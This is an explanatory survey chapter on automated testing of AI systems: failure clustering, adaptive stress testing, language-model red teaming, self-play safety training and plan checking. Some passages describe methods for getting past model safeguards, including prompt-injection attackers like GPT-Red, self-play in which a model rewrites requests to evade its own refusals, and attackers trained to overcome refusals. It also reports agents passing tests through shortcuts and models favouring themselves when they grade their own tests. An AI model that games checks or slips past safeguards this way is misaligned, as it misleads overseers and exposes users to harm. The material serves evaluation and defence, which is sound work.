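ProbeLLM has a model describe each error and combines that description with the question, because sorting failures by topic would group all mistakes about databases together, whatever their cause. An embedding model turns the combined text into a list of numbers, so that similar failures lie close together. A clustering algorithm then groups the failures in dense regions and leaves stray cases ungrouped.

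A model then describes each larger cluster, using a few typical failures along with failures from the cluster's edge, each paired with the most similar question that the target answered correctly. The pairs show where the failures stop. If the coding agent gets the New York question wrong but correctly counts the hours on an ordinary night, its trouble is with clock changes, not subtraction.

It is hard to tell whether a behaviour causes errors or is just a habit without also examining correct answers. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a judge model attributed 73% of the wrong answers from 18 models to errors in visual perception. It also noted behaviours such as hedging, but nobody had labelled the correct answers, so the data could not show whether models hedged more when they were wrong.

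One ProbeLLM cluster contained faulty database designs. The target model had created a separate table for authors, as good practice requires, but also kept an author column in the books table, so changing an author's name in one table could make it conflict with the other. This description gives a developer a specific fault to test for and fix, unlike a low score on database questions.

### What ProbeLLM found

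Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, using GPT-5.2 to generate the questions and judge the answers. They started from five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, language understanding, short programs, common sense and popular misconceptions, and ran 100 tests per benchmark on each model. Averaged over the benchmarks, GPT-oss-20b had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest, at 80%. Each test cost less than $0.10.

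The search also produced more varied failures than the original benchmarks did. Benchmark failures formed 2 clusters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4 for Llama 3.1 8B, while ProbeLLM's formed 11 and 19. When the researchers mixed equal numbers of failures from both sources and clustered them again, few clusters contained cases from both.

The program was compared with two earlier methods, AutoDetect and PAIR, on Llama 3.1 8B. AutoDetect looks for topics among low-scoring answers and writes harder questions about them. PAIR comes from adversarial search, which aims to make a model break its rules, so it serves more as a reference point than as a competing method.

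| | AutoDetect | PAIR | ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered wrongly, lowest to highest of five benchmarks | 38–67% | 35–46% | 71–90% |
| Cases that fitted no cluster | 61% | 77% | 37% |

Even ProbeLLM left many cases unexplained. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, half fitted no cluster.

A cluster description is a hypothesis. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, extends the approach to agents and adds a way to test the hypothesis. For example, if an agent computes a total from a spreadsheet but never saves the required report, the program proposes a cause and writes "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change the rest. One sibling might be a database query whose result the agent must save in another format. The mistake counts as a trait of the agent if there are at least three siblings and it recurs in at least two-thirds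 of them.

Of the 119 explanations that reached this stage, 94 had enough siblings to be judged. The mistake recurred often enough to meet the standard in 20 cases, less often in 26 and never in 48. So about half of the explanations did not hold on new tasks, though all had fitted the original trajectory. Some may have been wrong, and others may describe a difficulty specific to one task.

### Searching an encyclopedia for gaps

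ProbeLLM's generator has to produce its own topics, whereas *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) takes them from Wikipedia, whose 28.8 million paragraphs are far too many to test one by one. Its method, stochastic error ascent, starts with 40 random paragraphs. GPT-4o turns each into 25 multiple-choice questions, including rewordings, so that one unlucky phrasing isn't mistaken for a gap in knowledge. If the model being tested gets more than half wrong, the paragraph becomes a source for the next round, in which the program looks for similar articles and then similar paragraphs within them. The program also records which paragraph led to which, and drops sources whose descendants produce too few errors.

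Twenty rounds produced 20,000 questions per model. Writing them cost about $30, and answering them cost between $0.35 and $48, with reasoning models costing the most. With equal numbers of questions, the eight models had an average error rate of 38%, compared with 30% on questions from AutoBencher, an earlier method that builds benchmarks from chosen topics. In a control run on four of the models, the researchers picked paragraphs at random in every round, and the error rate barely rose.

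GPT-4o was also one of the eight targets, so it answered questions it had written itself. The test could still expose gaps in its knowledge, because it wrote the questions with access to the paragraph but had to answer them from memory.

### Models that invent their own tests

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) describes a method that gives the generator more freedom. A "scientist" model sees a random selection of earlier tasks and proposes a new family of tasks, written as Python code with instructions and a scoring rule. It compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it unless it is new in an interesting way. A "subject" model then attempts the tasks several times. The method archives consistent successes as capabilities and consistent failures as weaknesses.

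Over 5,000 rounds of testing itself, GPT-4o produced 1,330 tasks that passed the novelty filter. It solved a new logic riddle with 17 clues, but when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and change "dog" to "cat", it failed to replace "dog". About a fifth of its proposals were still new at the end, so the search had not run out of new tasks.

The model that acts as scientist affects what the search finds. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the scientist for GPT-4o, it wrote 2,873 new tasks, which covered most of the same subjects and added stranger ones, including languages for imaginary species. Lu, Hu and Clune therefore suggest using several scientists.

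| Method | Tester | Tested | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeLLM, main results | GPT-5.2 | 12 models | No |
| ProbeAgent | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | In part |
| Knowledge-base search | GPT-4o | 8 models, including GPT-4o | For one of the eight |
| Capability discovery | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Yes |
| Capability discovery | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | No |
| Capability discovery | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | No |

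Song and colleagues report that their search found about 40 times as many errors as capability discovery on the same budget. But they counted failed paragraphs for their own method and failed tasks for capability discovery. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because a missing fact about a minor painter is a much narrower failure than an inability to follow three instructions.

### Faulty questions and reference answers

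A wrong reference answer makes a correct response count as a failure. Computing the answer with tools reduces this risk but does not remove it. Suppose a question asks how many hours pass between 1 a.m. and 4 a.m. on a night when the clocks go forward an hour. If the generator subtracts the two local times in Python using the same time zone for both, Python ignores the clock change and returns three hours. The generator would then record the wrong answer, and an agent that correctly answered "two" would appear to have a gap.

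Five people with a background in computer science checked a sample of ProbeLLM's questions. They judged 96.4% of the questions unambiguous and 93.6% of the reference answers correct, and they agreed with the judge model's verdicts every time. An error rate of about 6% in the reference answers can account for a much larger share of the recorded failures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong reference answers, and a model misses 10% of the other 950 but answers all 50 faulty ones correctly and is marked wrong on them. The test records 95 real failures and 50 false ones, so about a third of the "gaps" are mistakes in the test. An adaptive search could make this worse, since the selection rule steers towards any area where the reference answers are often wrong.

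Something similar probably happened to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions that its makers chose because leading models failed them. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit in which FutureHouse, a research organisation, checked 321 chemistry and biology questions. Published research contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, and the rest depended on interpretation. Ríos traces the errors to the rule for selecting questions. Expert reviewers also spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

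A human check can miss problems that the checkers don't look for. Song and colleagues had five students compare 1,000 questions with their source paragraphs from Wikipedia, and all 1,000 passed. This shows that GPT-4o copied the facts faithfully when it wrote the questions, but not that Wikipedia was right or that each question was clear without its paragraph, which the model being tested could not see.

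Ambiguity can also produce false successes. People judged 92.2% of GPT-4o's self-made tasks clear and valid, and its automatic scoring mostly matched theirs, though it was slightly lenient and less reliable on very difficult tasks. In one showcased success, GPT-4o had to identify a solid from three views. Read literally, the front view is 7 units tall and the side view is 5, so no such solid exists, but GPT-4o passed by describing a pyramid.

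Tests for agents have more parts that can break, including the working environment and the program that checks the result. Huang, Ma and colleagues first ran each candidate test twice, to confirm that a reference solution passed and that doing nothing failed. These runs eliminated 349 of 1,451 candidates. A reviewing model then read the instructions and the checker, and rejected another 638. The most common reason was that an agent could pass by taking a shortcut instead of doing the work, which neither run would reveal. Some of those rejections may have been mistaken, but running a test is not enough to validate it.

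Automatic reviewers miss flaws too. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a tool that checks multiple-choice questions for answers available online, shortcuts and bad wording. When the tool used GPT-5 to read Google results, 86% of the questions it flagged as available online really were, but it missed many others.

### Blind spots shared by tester and target

If the system that generates a test and the system being tested share a false belief, the reference answer will contain the same error and the wrong answer will be marked correct. People rarely examine passes, so this error is harder to discover than a correct answer marked wrong.

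Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the arithmetic for two models that judge the same claims. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If both rates are 10%, independent errors would coincide on 1% of false claims. Using one way of reading the models' internal states, the researchers found an average error correlation of 0.36 within model families, which would raise the overlap to 4.2%. The average across families was 0.26, which would raise it to 3.3%, so using a tester from another family reduces shared errors only modestly. In the experiments, which covered 15 open models, the measured rate of shared acceptance was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second way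 of reading the internal states, the rate was slightly higher across families than within them.

Pooling many models does not solve the problem either. The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) defended its model-written reference answers by arguing that at least one leading model would have disagreed with a wrong one. The results in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) count against relying on this. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reliably show which one to believe. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Errors may become harder to catch by comparing models as the models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree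 more often when they are wrong.

When models agree on an answer that differs from the reference answer, the reference may also be wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined 15 models that erred in the same direction on the same estimation problems. Similar training text, the design of the problems or a faulty answer key could have caused this. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, too few to explain most of the shared error.

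A model that tests itself can also favor itself. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had models write translation tests and score the results. Each model ranked itself first, regardless of its peers' rankings, and the bias came from both the choice of test material and the scoring. *Silencer* (2025) found a similar bias in mathematics and language understanding, though some models did worse than expected on model-made tests in general.

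ProbeLLM allows a rough comparison of GPT-5.2's results on questions written by different models. In one set of runs, GPT-5.2 apparently wrote the questions as well as answering them. It answered 29% wrongly, and its failures formed 5 clusters. It answered 32% wrongly when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions and 46% wrongly when Llama 3.3 70B did, with 10 clusters of failures in each case. The other models' questions may have exposed gaps that its own questions missed. But a weaker model probably also writes more wrong reference answers, which would raise the error rate too.

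One partial remedy needs no reference answer. Gorbett and colleagues present two models with a claim and its opposite separately, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. The check misses cases where both models consistently accept only the false claim, so sources that don't depend on any model's memory, such as documents and executed code, are still necessary.

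### Discovered failures and failure rates

The "error rate" in ProbeLLM is the share of generated questions that a model got wrong. Because the search looks for questions the model is likely to get wrong, Llama 3.1 8B's 80% does not show how often it fails in ordinary use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 59% and GPT-oss-20b 37%, but these rates cannot be used to rank the models because each faced questions adapted to its own mistakes.

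Suppose the coding agent gets 80% of questions about clock changes wrong and 2% of other questions about time. If 1% of its ordinary work involves clock changes, its failure rate there is

0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 2% ≈ 2.8%.

If a search finds the weakness and spends 90 of its 100 tests on it, the measured failure rate will be about 72%. Both figures are correct, but only the smaller one measures how often users will meet the problem. The larger one shows that the search works. Converting one to the other requires knowing how common each kind of question is in real work, which can't be learned from the search.

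Tests that people write after seeing failures also make the pattern of failures look stronger. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how models apply rules with nested exceptions, added harder spacecraft scenarios after its original 48 scenarios had shown a pattern of mistakes. The additions made that pattern look stronger.

Huang, Ma and colleagues kept the failure counts from their search separate from failure rates measured on a shared set of environments. The search found 87 failures for the model Kimi K3, the fifth-highest count among 22 combinations of model and harness. But when they ran agents on the same five environments, 18 trials each, Kimi K3 had the lowest failure rate, at 22%. GPT-5.4-nano had the highest, at 94%. The counts depended on which tasks each search reached and how long it ran. The matched rates describe only those five environments, which the researchers selected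 because they separated strong agents from weak ones.

A search that finds no failures is just as hard to convert into a failure rate. If an agent passes 100 tasks drawn at random from its ordinary work, its failure rate on that work is probably below 3%, since an agent that failed 3% of the time would pass all 100 only about one time in 20. Passing 100 questions from a generator supports no such limit, because the generator may not have produced any on a topic the agent gets wrong, such as clocks.

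## Searching for the conditions that make a system fail

Some failures appear only under an unusual combination of conditions. The reservation program might handle each request correctly in isolation, yet double-book a room when a request arrives halfway through a file import. Tests drawn from ordinary use would rarely contain that combination. Red teaming tests a system by deliberately searching, as an adversary would, for inputs or conditions that make it fail.

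Red teaming goes back to American military simulations of the 1960s meant to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). In work on AI, *STAR* (2024) uses the term for any adversarial probing of a system to understand how it fails. An ordinary test set estimates how often a system fails on average under typical conditions, while red teaming looks for the conditions where it is most likely to fail. A system that fails once in a million requests on average may still fail every time under one particular condition.

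In this search, a proposer chooses the conditions, the target system runs under them, and a judge decides whether the target failed. People, search algorithms and language models can all act as proposer or judge, and a weakness in either can leave a fault in the target undetected.

### Adaptive stress testing

Large aircraft carry collision avoidance systems that track nearby traffic and tell pilots to climb or descend, usually 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched for failures in ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

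The researchers ran the ACAS X software on simulated aircraft in one-second steps. Simulated pilots followed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The search controlled the disturbances (random events outside the system under test), which here were the turns, climbs and speed changes that pilots made on their own initiative. For encounters between two aircraft, a statistical model built from US radar data gave the probability of each manoeuvre.

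The search treats the choice of disturbances as a Markov decision process with this reward:

- at each step, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance
- at the end, a fixed bonus if the aircraft nearly collided
- at the end, if they did not, minus the distance between them at their closest point.

The distance penalty steers the search towards encounters that came close to failing. A large enough bonus makes any failure score higher than any miss, and the logarithms then favour the likeliest failure, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose the bonus is 100 and an encounter has three disturbances:

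| Probabilities of the disturbances | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Miss by 600 feet | ln 0.125 − 600 ≈ −602 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.0001 | Near-collision | ln 0.000025 + 100 ≈ 89.4 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | Near-collision | ln 0.01 + 100 ≈ 95.4 |

ACAS X came as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers could neither read nor set. The search therefore chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the search could return to a promising moment by replaying them. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), using seeds also avoids having to control the simulator piece by piece, which would be hard because it combines models of sensors, aircraft and pilots. A tree search related to ProbeLLM's chose which seeds to try next.

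Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated runs for each, and found near-collisions in 18. Random sampling found none in the same computing time. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so that pilot was below the other aircraft when starting to climb. Most of the near-collisions had several causes.

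The search also found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters among three aircraft. Some of these exposed a flaw in how the aircraft coordinate. ACAS X units exchange messages in pairs to settle which aircraft climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others go around it. In the encounters that exposed the flaw, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

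To compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS, the researchers ran both systems in parallel simulators and rewarded the search when only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting encounters, the search returned 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. In some of the 28, ACAS X had waited longer before alerting the pilots, which normally prevents unnecessary alerts.

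*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the method's tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which used less computation and found failures that were more likely to occur. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), the method found a predicted flight path in which an arc ran about 3 nautical miles past its intended end.

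### Why the likeliest failure is the most useful

In many settings, a search can always find some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into a self-driving car's lane too late for any software to avoid the crash, which gives the designer nothing to fix. Finding the most likely failure is more useful because it shows the conditions the system will probably meet first.

The probability of a failure also matters when fixing it has drawbacks. Some of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found began when a pilot in level flight suddenly accelerated towards an aircraft that was about to pass. Earlier alerts would prevent some of these, but they would also interrupt many safe flights. The designer has to know how rare the manoeuvre is before deciding whether to issue alerts earlier.

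The ranking depends on the accuracy of the model of disturbances. The simulator left out the traffic warnings that pilots receive before the first instruction, so it probably made sudden manoeuvres look more common than they are. The most likely single path may also belong to a rare kind of failure. Suppose a double booking can result from one sequence of events with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or from any of 1,000 other sequences that share a different cause and each have a probability of 1 in a million. The search would return the first sequence, although the other cause is ten times as likely to produce a double booking.

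The share of searches that find a failure, like ProbeLLM's error rates, does not measure how often a system fails. Lee and colleagues found near-collisions in 18% of the two-aircraft encounters they searched, but ordinary simulations of a later ACAS X version found them in 0.017% of about six million encounters.

### Language models as testers

The conditions that make a chatbot fail are mostly pieces of text, and people used to write these test cases by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write them for another. They tested a DeepMind chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the test cases, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive language judged the chatbot's replies.

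The proposer first wrote half a million questions from a one-line prompt asking for questions to put to someone. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%). The researchers then used these failures as examples in the prompt, as training data, or as the starting point for reinforcement learning that rewarded the proposer when the chatbot's reply was offensive. Reinforcement learning raised the share of offensive replies to more than 40%, but the proposer mostly repeated one successful pattern, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

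Penalizing the proposer for drifting from its original way of writing limited this collapse. The penalty resembles the log-probability term in adaptive stress testing, since both keep the search near plausible conditions. But the penalty depends on how likely a language model is to write a question, which may differ from how likely a user is to ask it.

The failures suggested specific repairs. For instance, one offensive joke occurred 546 times in the training text, and developers could delete it there. Of the 100 phrases most associated with offensive replies, 37 did not appear in an earlier collection of conversations by paid human adversaries. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that none of the human participants elicited a reply that the judge scored above 0.5 for toxicity, while an automated search did. However, the judge appears to have been wrong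 to give 0.99 to one reply the search elicited, which explained that a cat cannot be a friend because it is not sentient.

Proposers have since learned to adapt to their targets, which now include agents. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an agent reads. The model drafts an attack, tries it on the target, and revises it based on the result. Its attacks are limited, for example to altering one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and it gets no reward for an attack that breaks the limits. During training it faced varied defenders, which were rewarded for resisting attacks and finishing their original tasks. The training used as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. In scenarios from a 2025 competition, GPT-Red succeeded more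 often than human red-teamers. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) also trains the evaluator through self-play, and penalises the attacker for a lack of diversity.

### Letting each result guide the next test

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, September 2026) describes a Microsoft program that, without retraining any model, follows up on the failures it finds, which a fixed set of test prompts can't do. The program stores every result by category of risk, such as unsupported claims or an agent that exceeds its permissions. It tries each of 12 categories once, then concentrates on those that have produced failures. A language model writes the next test, using recent results and sometimes a case from an existing benchmark. The model must vary features such as the language, format or setting, so that the program doesn't keep repeating one test that exposed a failure.

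To choose a category, the program draws a random number for each from a beta distribution and takes the highest. For a category with *n* tests and *f* failures, the distribution is

Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1).

A category with 4 failures in 6 tests has an average draw of 5/8, or 0.625. The draw for an untested category is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, so it would be higher than the first category's draw 37.5% of the time. The draw for a category with no failures in 20 tests would be higher about once in 5,000 times. Like ProbeLLM's score, the draws balance testing categories that have produced many failures against testing those that have had few tests.

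Zhang and colleagues compared this search with replaying benchmark prompts unchanged. On tool-using agents, the fixed prompts exposed almost no failures, while the adaptive search found many in every target. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from results, because part of the gain may come from having a strong model rewrite the prompts. Adding a test set that the same model rewrote once, without feedback, would have separated the two effects.

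In another experiment, seven models took turns as proposer and judge while Kimi K2.6 remained the target. The measured failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0% across the 49 pairings. Three of the models show the pattern:

| Proposer | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed prompts) | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.3% | 24.3% | 9.7% |
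| GPT-5.5 | 27.7% | 51.0% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.1% | 11.4% | 22.0% |

The choice of proposer accounted for 73.9% of the variation across all pairings and the choice of judge for 5.6%. The remaining 20.5% depended on the particular pairing or on chance, since each pairing ran only once. The judge affects the search as well as the score, because its verdicts determine which categories the program revisits. That may be why the three judges gave the same failure rate on the fixed prompts but diverged widely when GPT-5.5 wrote the tests. Running more tests did not remove this disagreement, and by 285 tests each judge's failure rate had almost stopped changing, at levels between 27.7% and 77.0%.

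Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best proposer need not be the best judge. Their experiment doesn't establish this, though it is sensible advice for assigning the roles. GPT-5.5 had the highest average failure rate both as proposer and as judge, but a high rate doesn't show that a judge is accurate. Six models reviewed 282 verdicts and agreed with 98.9% of them, but all the verdicts came from Kimi and none had a human label. Ranking the judges would require responses whose correct verdicts are already known.

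### Training models to find their own failures

One model can also act as both proposer and target. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained models from the Llama and Qwen families this way. The model rewrites a request to get past its own safeguards, then answers the rewritten request without access to the reasoning behind the rewrite. A separate judge model scores the exchange. If the reply is harmful, the attacking role gains as many points as the defending role loses. Half of the original requests are harmless, and the defending role loses points for refusing them, so it cannot win by refusing everything.

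The researchers prove that in a simplified version of this game, the defender's replies are all safe at an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy. A refusal scores zero and a harmful reply scores below zero. The defender can always score zero by refusing everything, so it must score at least zero at an equilibrium. If any prompt still drew a harmful reply, the attacker could switch to that prompt and push the defender's score below zero, which would contradict the equilibrium. However, "safe" means rated safe by the judge model, and actual training may not reach an equilibrium.

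Results for Qwen2.5-14B, measured as the share of attempts that drew a harmful reply, show how far practice falls short of the guarantee:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful requests from a fixed set | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Disguised harmful requests from another fixed set | 74.2% | 37.2% |
| Attacks that adapt over several turns | 76% | 66% |

Self-play kept the attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker, against a fixed target, 86.3% of its attacks relied on one tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

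Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a more direct form of self-diagnosis but report no experiment on it. A model would receive a rule and write inputs that it predicts will make it break the rule. A program would run these inputs on the same model and use those that caused a violation in further training.

The proposal leaves open whether success would reflect self-knowledge. A model might find violations by learning which inputs break language models in general. If its inputs worked equally well on a different model, they would be evidence of skill at attacking models rather than self-knowledge. The model could also meet the objective by becoming easier to break, so training would need to hold its ordinary behaviour fixed while it learned to predict its failures.

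Some loops already turn discovered failures into new safeguards. OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its precursors in training each production model since GPT-5.2. Slater (2025), in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, built a loop that adds filters around the target without changing it. The loop follows the monitor, analyse, plan and execute steps of autonomic computing. GPT-4o checks each reply and blocks harmful ones. For each blocked reply, GPT-4 Turbo writes a rule, based on a text pattern or similarity in meaning, that the program applies to later requests.

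Over five trials of 520 attacks each, 0.27% of attacks produced a harmful reply that reached the user. The learned rules alone stopped 68.5% of previously unseen attacks, so the low overall rate depends on GPT-4o checking every reply that gets past them. A harmful reply that GPT-4o misses reaches the user and produces no new rule.

### What a clean result means

A red-team search that finds nothing may mean that the target is robust, or that the search was too weak to find its failures. Suppose a proposer produces a failing condition with probability *q* on each test, and the judge recognises the failure with probability *s*. If the tests are independent and the target always fails under that condition, the chance that *n* tests report no failures is

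(1 − *qs*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *q* is 1 in 10,000 and *s* is 80%, a run of 1,000 tests misses the failure 92% of the time, while a run of 100,000 would almost certainly find it. But if the proposer never produces the condition, *q* is zero and no number of tests would find the failure.

Weak proposers reduce *q*. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Kimi's measured failure rate was 8.1% on tests written by Gemini and 27.7% on tests written by GPT-5.5, with Claude judging both. Perez and colleagues used 100,000 questions to test whether their chatbot gave out home addresses. One reply contained something that looked like an address, apparently invented, and they concluded that the risk was low. That conclusion holds for questions like the ones they generated and for addresses in the format their program recognised.

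A target can also look safe because the proposer refused to write some of the tests. Models trained to avoid harmful content may decline to write tests about it, so *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) includes an early training stage in which the attacker learns to overcome its own refusals. If a proposer refuses 900 of 1,000 requests, a report of "no failures in 1,000 tests" rests on only 100 tests. The refusals probably cluster around the most dangerous subjects, which then go untested. Testers should therefore report how many valid tests reached the target in each category.

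A lenient judge lowers *s*. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the score at which the judge counts a reply as harmful, which catches more failures but also causes more false alarms. Testers of agents can sometimes avoid relying on the judge's opinion. Zhang and colleagues, for example, planted a marker in the simulated environment that showed whether an agent had followed an injected instruction.

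Small test budgets are especially misleading when the search has to learn from its results. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, the first 12 tests covered every category and found nothing. The 13th found a failure, and the program then spent 67% of its remaining tests on the two weakest categories. With a budget of 12 tests, the program would have found no failures in the same target. Wallace and colleagues likewise found that attacks succeed more often as the attacker gets more attempts, particularly when it can learn from each one.

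Even an extensive search cannot find failures that the test environment excludes. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, sensors had no noise and pilots always followed instructions after a fixed delay, so the search could not have found a near-collision caused by a faulty reading or a pilot who ignored an instruction. Formal verification can prove that no failure exists, but only within a mathematical model of the system, which engineers often have to simplify to make the proof feasible.

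A search that finds no failures is stronger evidence of safety if the same search can find faults that are known to exist. The adaptive stress tests did this when they found the coordination flaw that the ACAS X developers already knew about. GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, so its failure to break a new model would normally be good evidence that the model is robust. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.6 because OpenAI trained it on GPT-Red's attacks, and it may have learned to resist specifically the kinds of attack GPT-Red uses. An attacker that wasn't used in training would provide a stronger test.

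## Checking plans and finished work, alone and in a team

An agent can do well on general tests and still get the task at hand wrong, so it also has to check its plan before acting and its work before handing it in. In a team, agents can check one another.

### Faults in a plan

A plan can fail because a step needs something that no earlier step provides, because a step is missing, or because the requirements contradict one another. Planning languages such as STRIPS make these faults checkable by describing the world as a set of facts. Each action lists the facts it needs (its preconditions), the facts it removes and the facts it adds. If *s* is the set of facts that hold now, an action *a* can run only when *s* contains all of its preconditions. Afterwards the facts are

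*s*′ = (*s* − removed(*a*)) ∪ added(*a*).

A plan is valid if every action can run in turn and the final set of facts includes the goal.

Suppose the coding agent must convert the reservation database from an old format to a new one. Bookings are open at the start and must be open at the end.

| Action | Needs | Removes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause bookings | Bookings open | Bookings open | Bookings paused |
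| Back up | Bookings paused | Nothing | Current backup |
| Convert | Bookings paused, current backup, old format | Old format | New format |
| Resume bookings | Bookings paused | Bookings paused, current backup | Bookings open |

The agent plans to back up, pause bookings, convert and resume bookings. A checker rejects the plan at the first step because bookings must be paused before a backup, which could otherwise miss reservations that arrive while it runs. Swapping the first two steps makes the plan valid. If the agent omits the step that resumes bookings, every action can still run, but bookings won't be open at the end.

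It is harder to establish that requirements conflict. If the owner adds that customers must be able to book at all times, no order of these actions will work, because bookings must be paused for the conversion. A checker that looks at one plan at a time would keep rejecting plans. Showing that the task is impossible as stated requires searching all possible plans or reasoning about the requirements directly.

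A sound checker never accepts a plan that breaks the written rules, but the rules may be incomplete. If they omit the fact that the nightly file import writes to the database even while bookings are paused, a plan that passes the check can still corrupt the data. Rehearsing the plan on a copy of the system can expose side effects that nobody wrote down, but it would miss this one unless the import ran during the rehearsal.

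The proof of a large theorem also begins as a plan, which splits the theorem into smaller statements to prove. In August 2026, Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They took 11 days and wrote it in Lean, a language for proofs that software can check step by step. A false statement can't be proved, so other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, this caught several false statements early.

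One agent had estimated that a statement would take a few days to prove, but another noticed that the proof idea relied on Ribet's level-lowering theorem, which the project expected to take months. The second agent then found a way around the theorem for the particular curve used in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, though not for the general statement.

### Can a language model criticise its own plan?

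In an early experiment, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had GPT-4 both write plans and judge them. Self-criticism appeared to make the results worse, especially compared with a system that used a sound external checker, and GPT-4 approved a notable number of invalid plans.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) divided self-criticism into judging a solution, writing a critique and using the critique. On three reasoning and planning tasks, models did poorly at all three steps, and the accumulated errors often made the final answer worse than the first guess. Performance improved when a sound external program supplied the verdict and the critique. But models could also get good results without any critique if they made many guesses and the program picked out a correct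 one.

That method depends heavily on the checker. Suppose each plan the agent guesses has a 20% chance of being right, and the agent keeps guessing until the checker accepts one. With a sound checker, the accepted plan is certain to be right. If the checker accepts every right plan but also a tenth of the wrong ones, the chance falls to 71% by Bayes' rule, and if it accepts half of the wrong ones, to 33%. Allowing more guesses doesn't help, because it also gives wrong plans more chances to pass.

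According to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Jie Huang and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems when asked to correct themselves without outside feedback.

Revision can do harm because it puts correct answers at risk. If a model starts with accuracy *a*, keeps a share *k* of its right answers and repairs a share *c* of its wrong ones, its accuracy after revision is

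*ak* + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Suppose a model rechecks its answers unprompted and changes 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. If it was right 60% of the time, it loses 3 percentage points of accuracy and has to fix 7.5% of its errors to break even. If it was right 95% of the time, it loses 4.75 points and has to fix 95% of its errors. As models improve, unprompted rechecking therefore has to become much more selective to be worthwhile.

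### Self-correction in newer models

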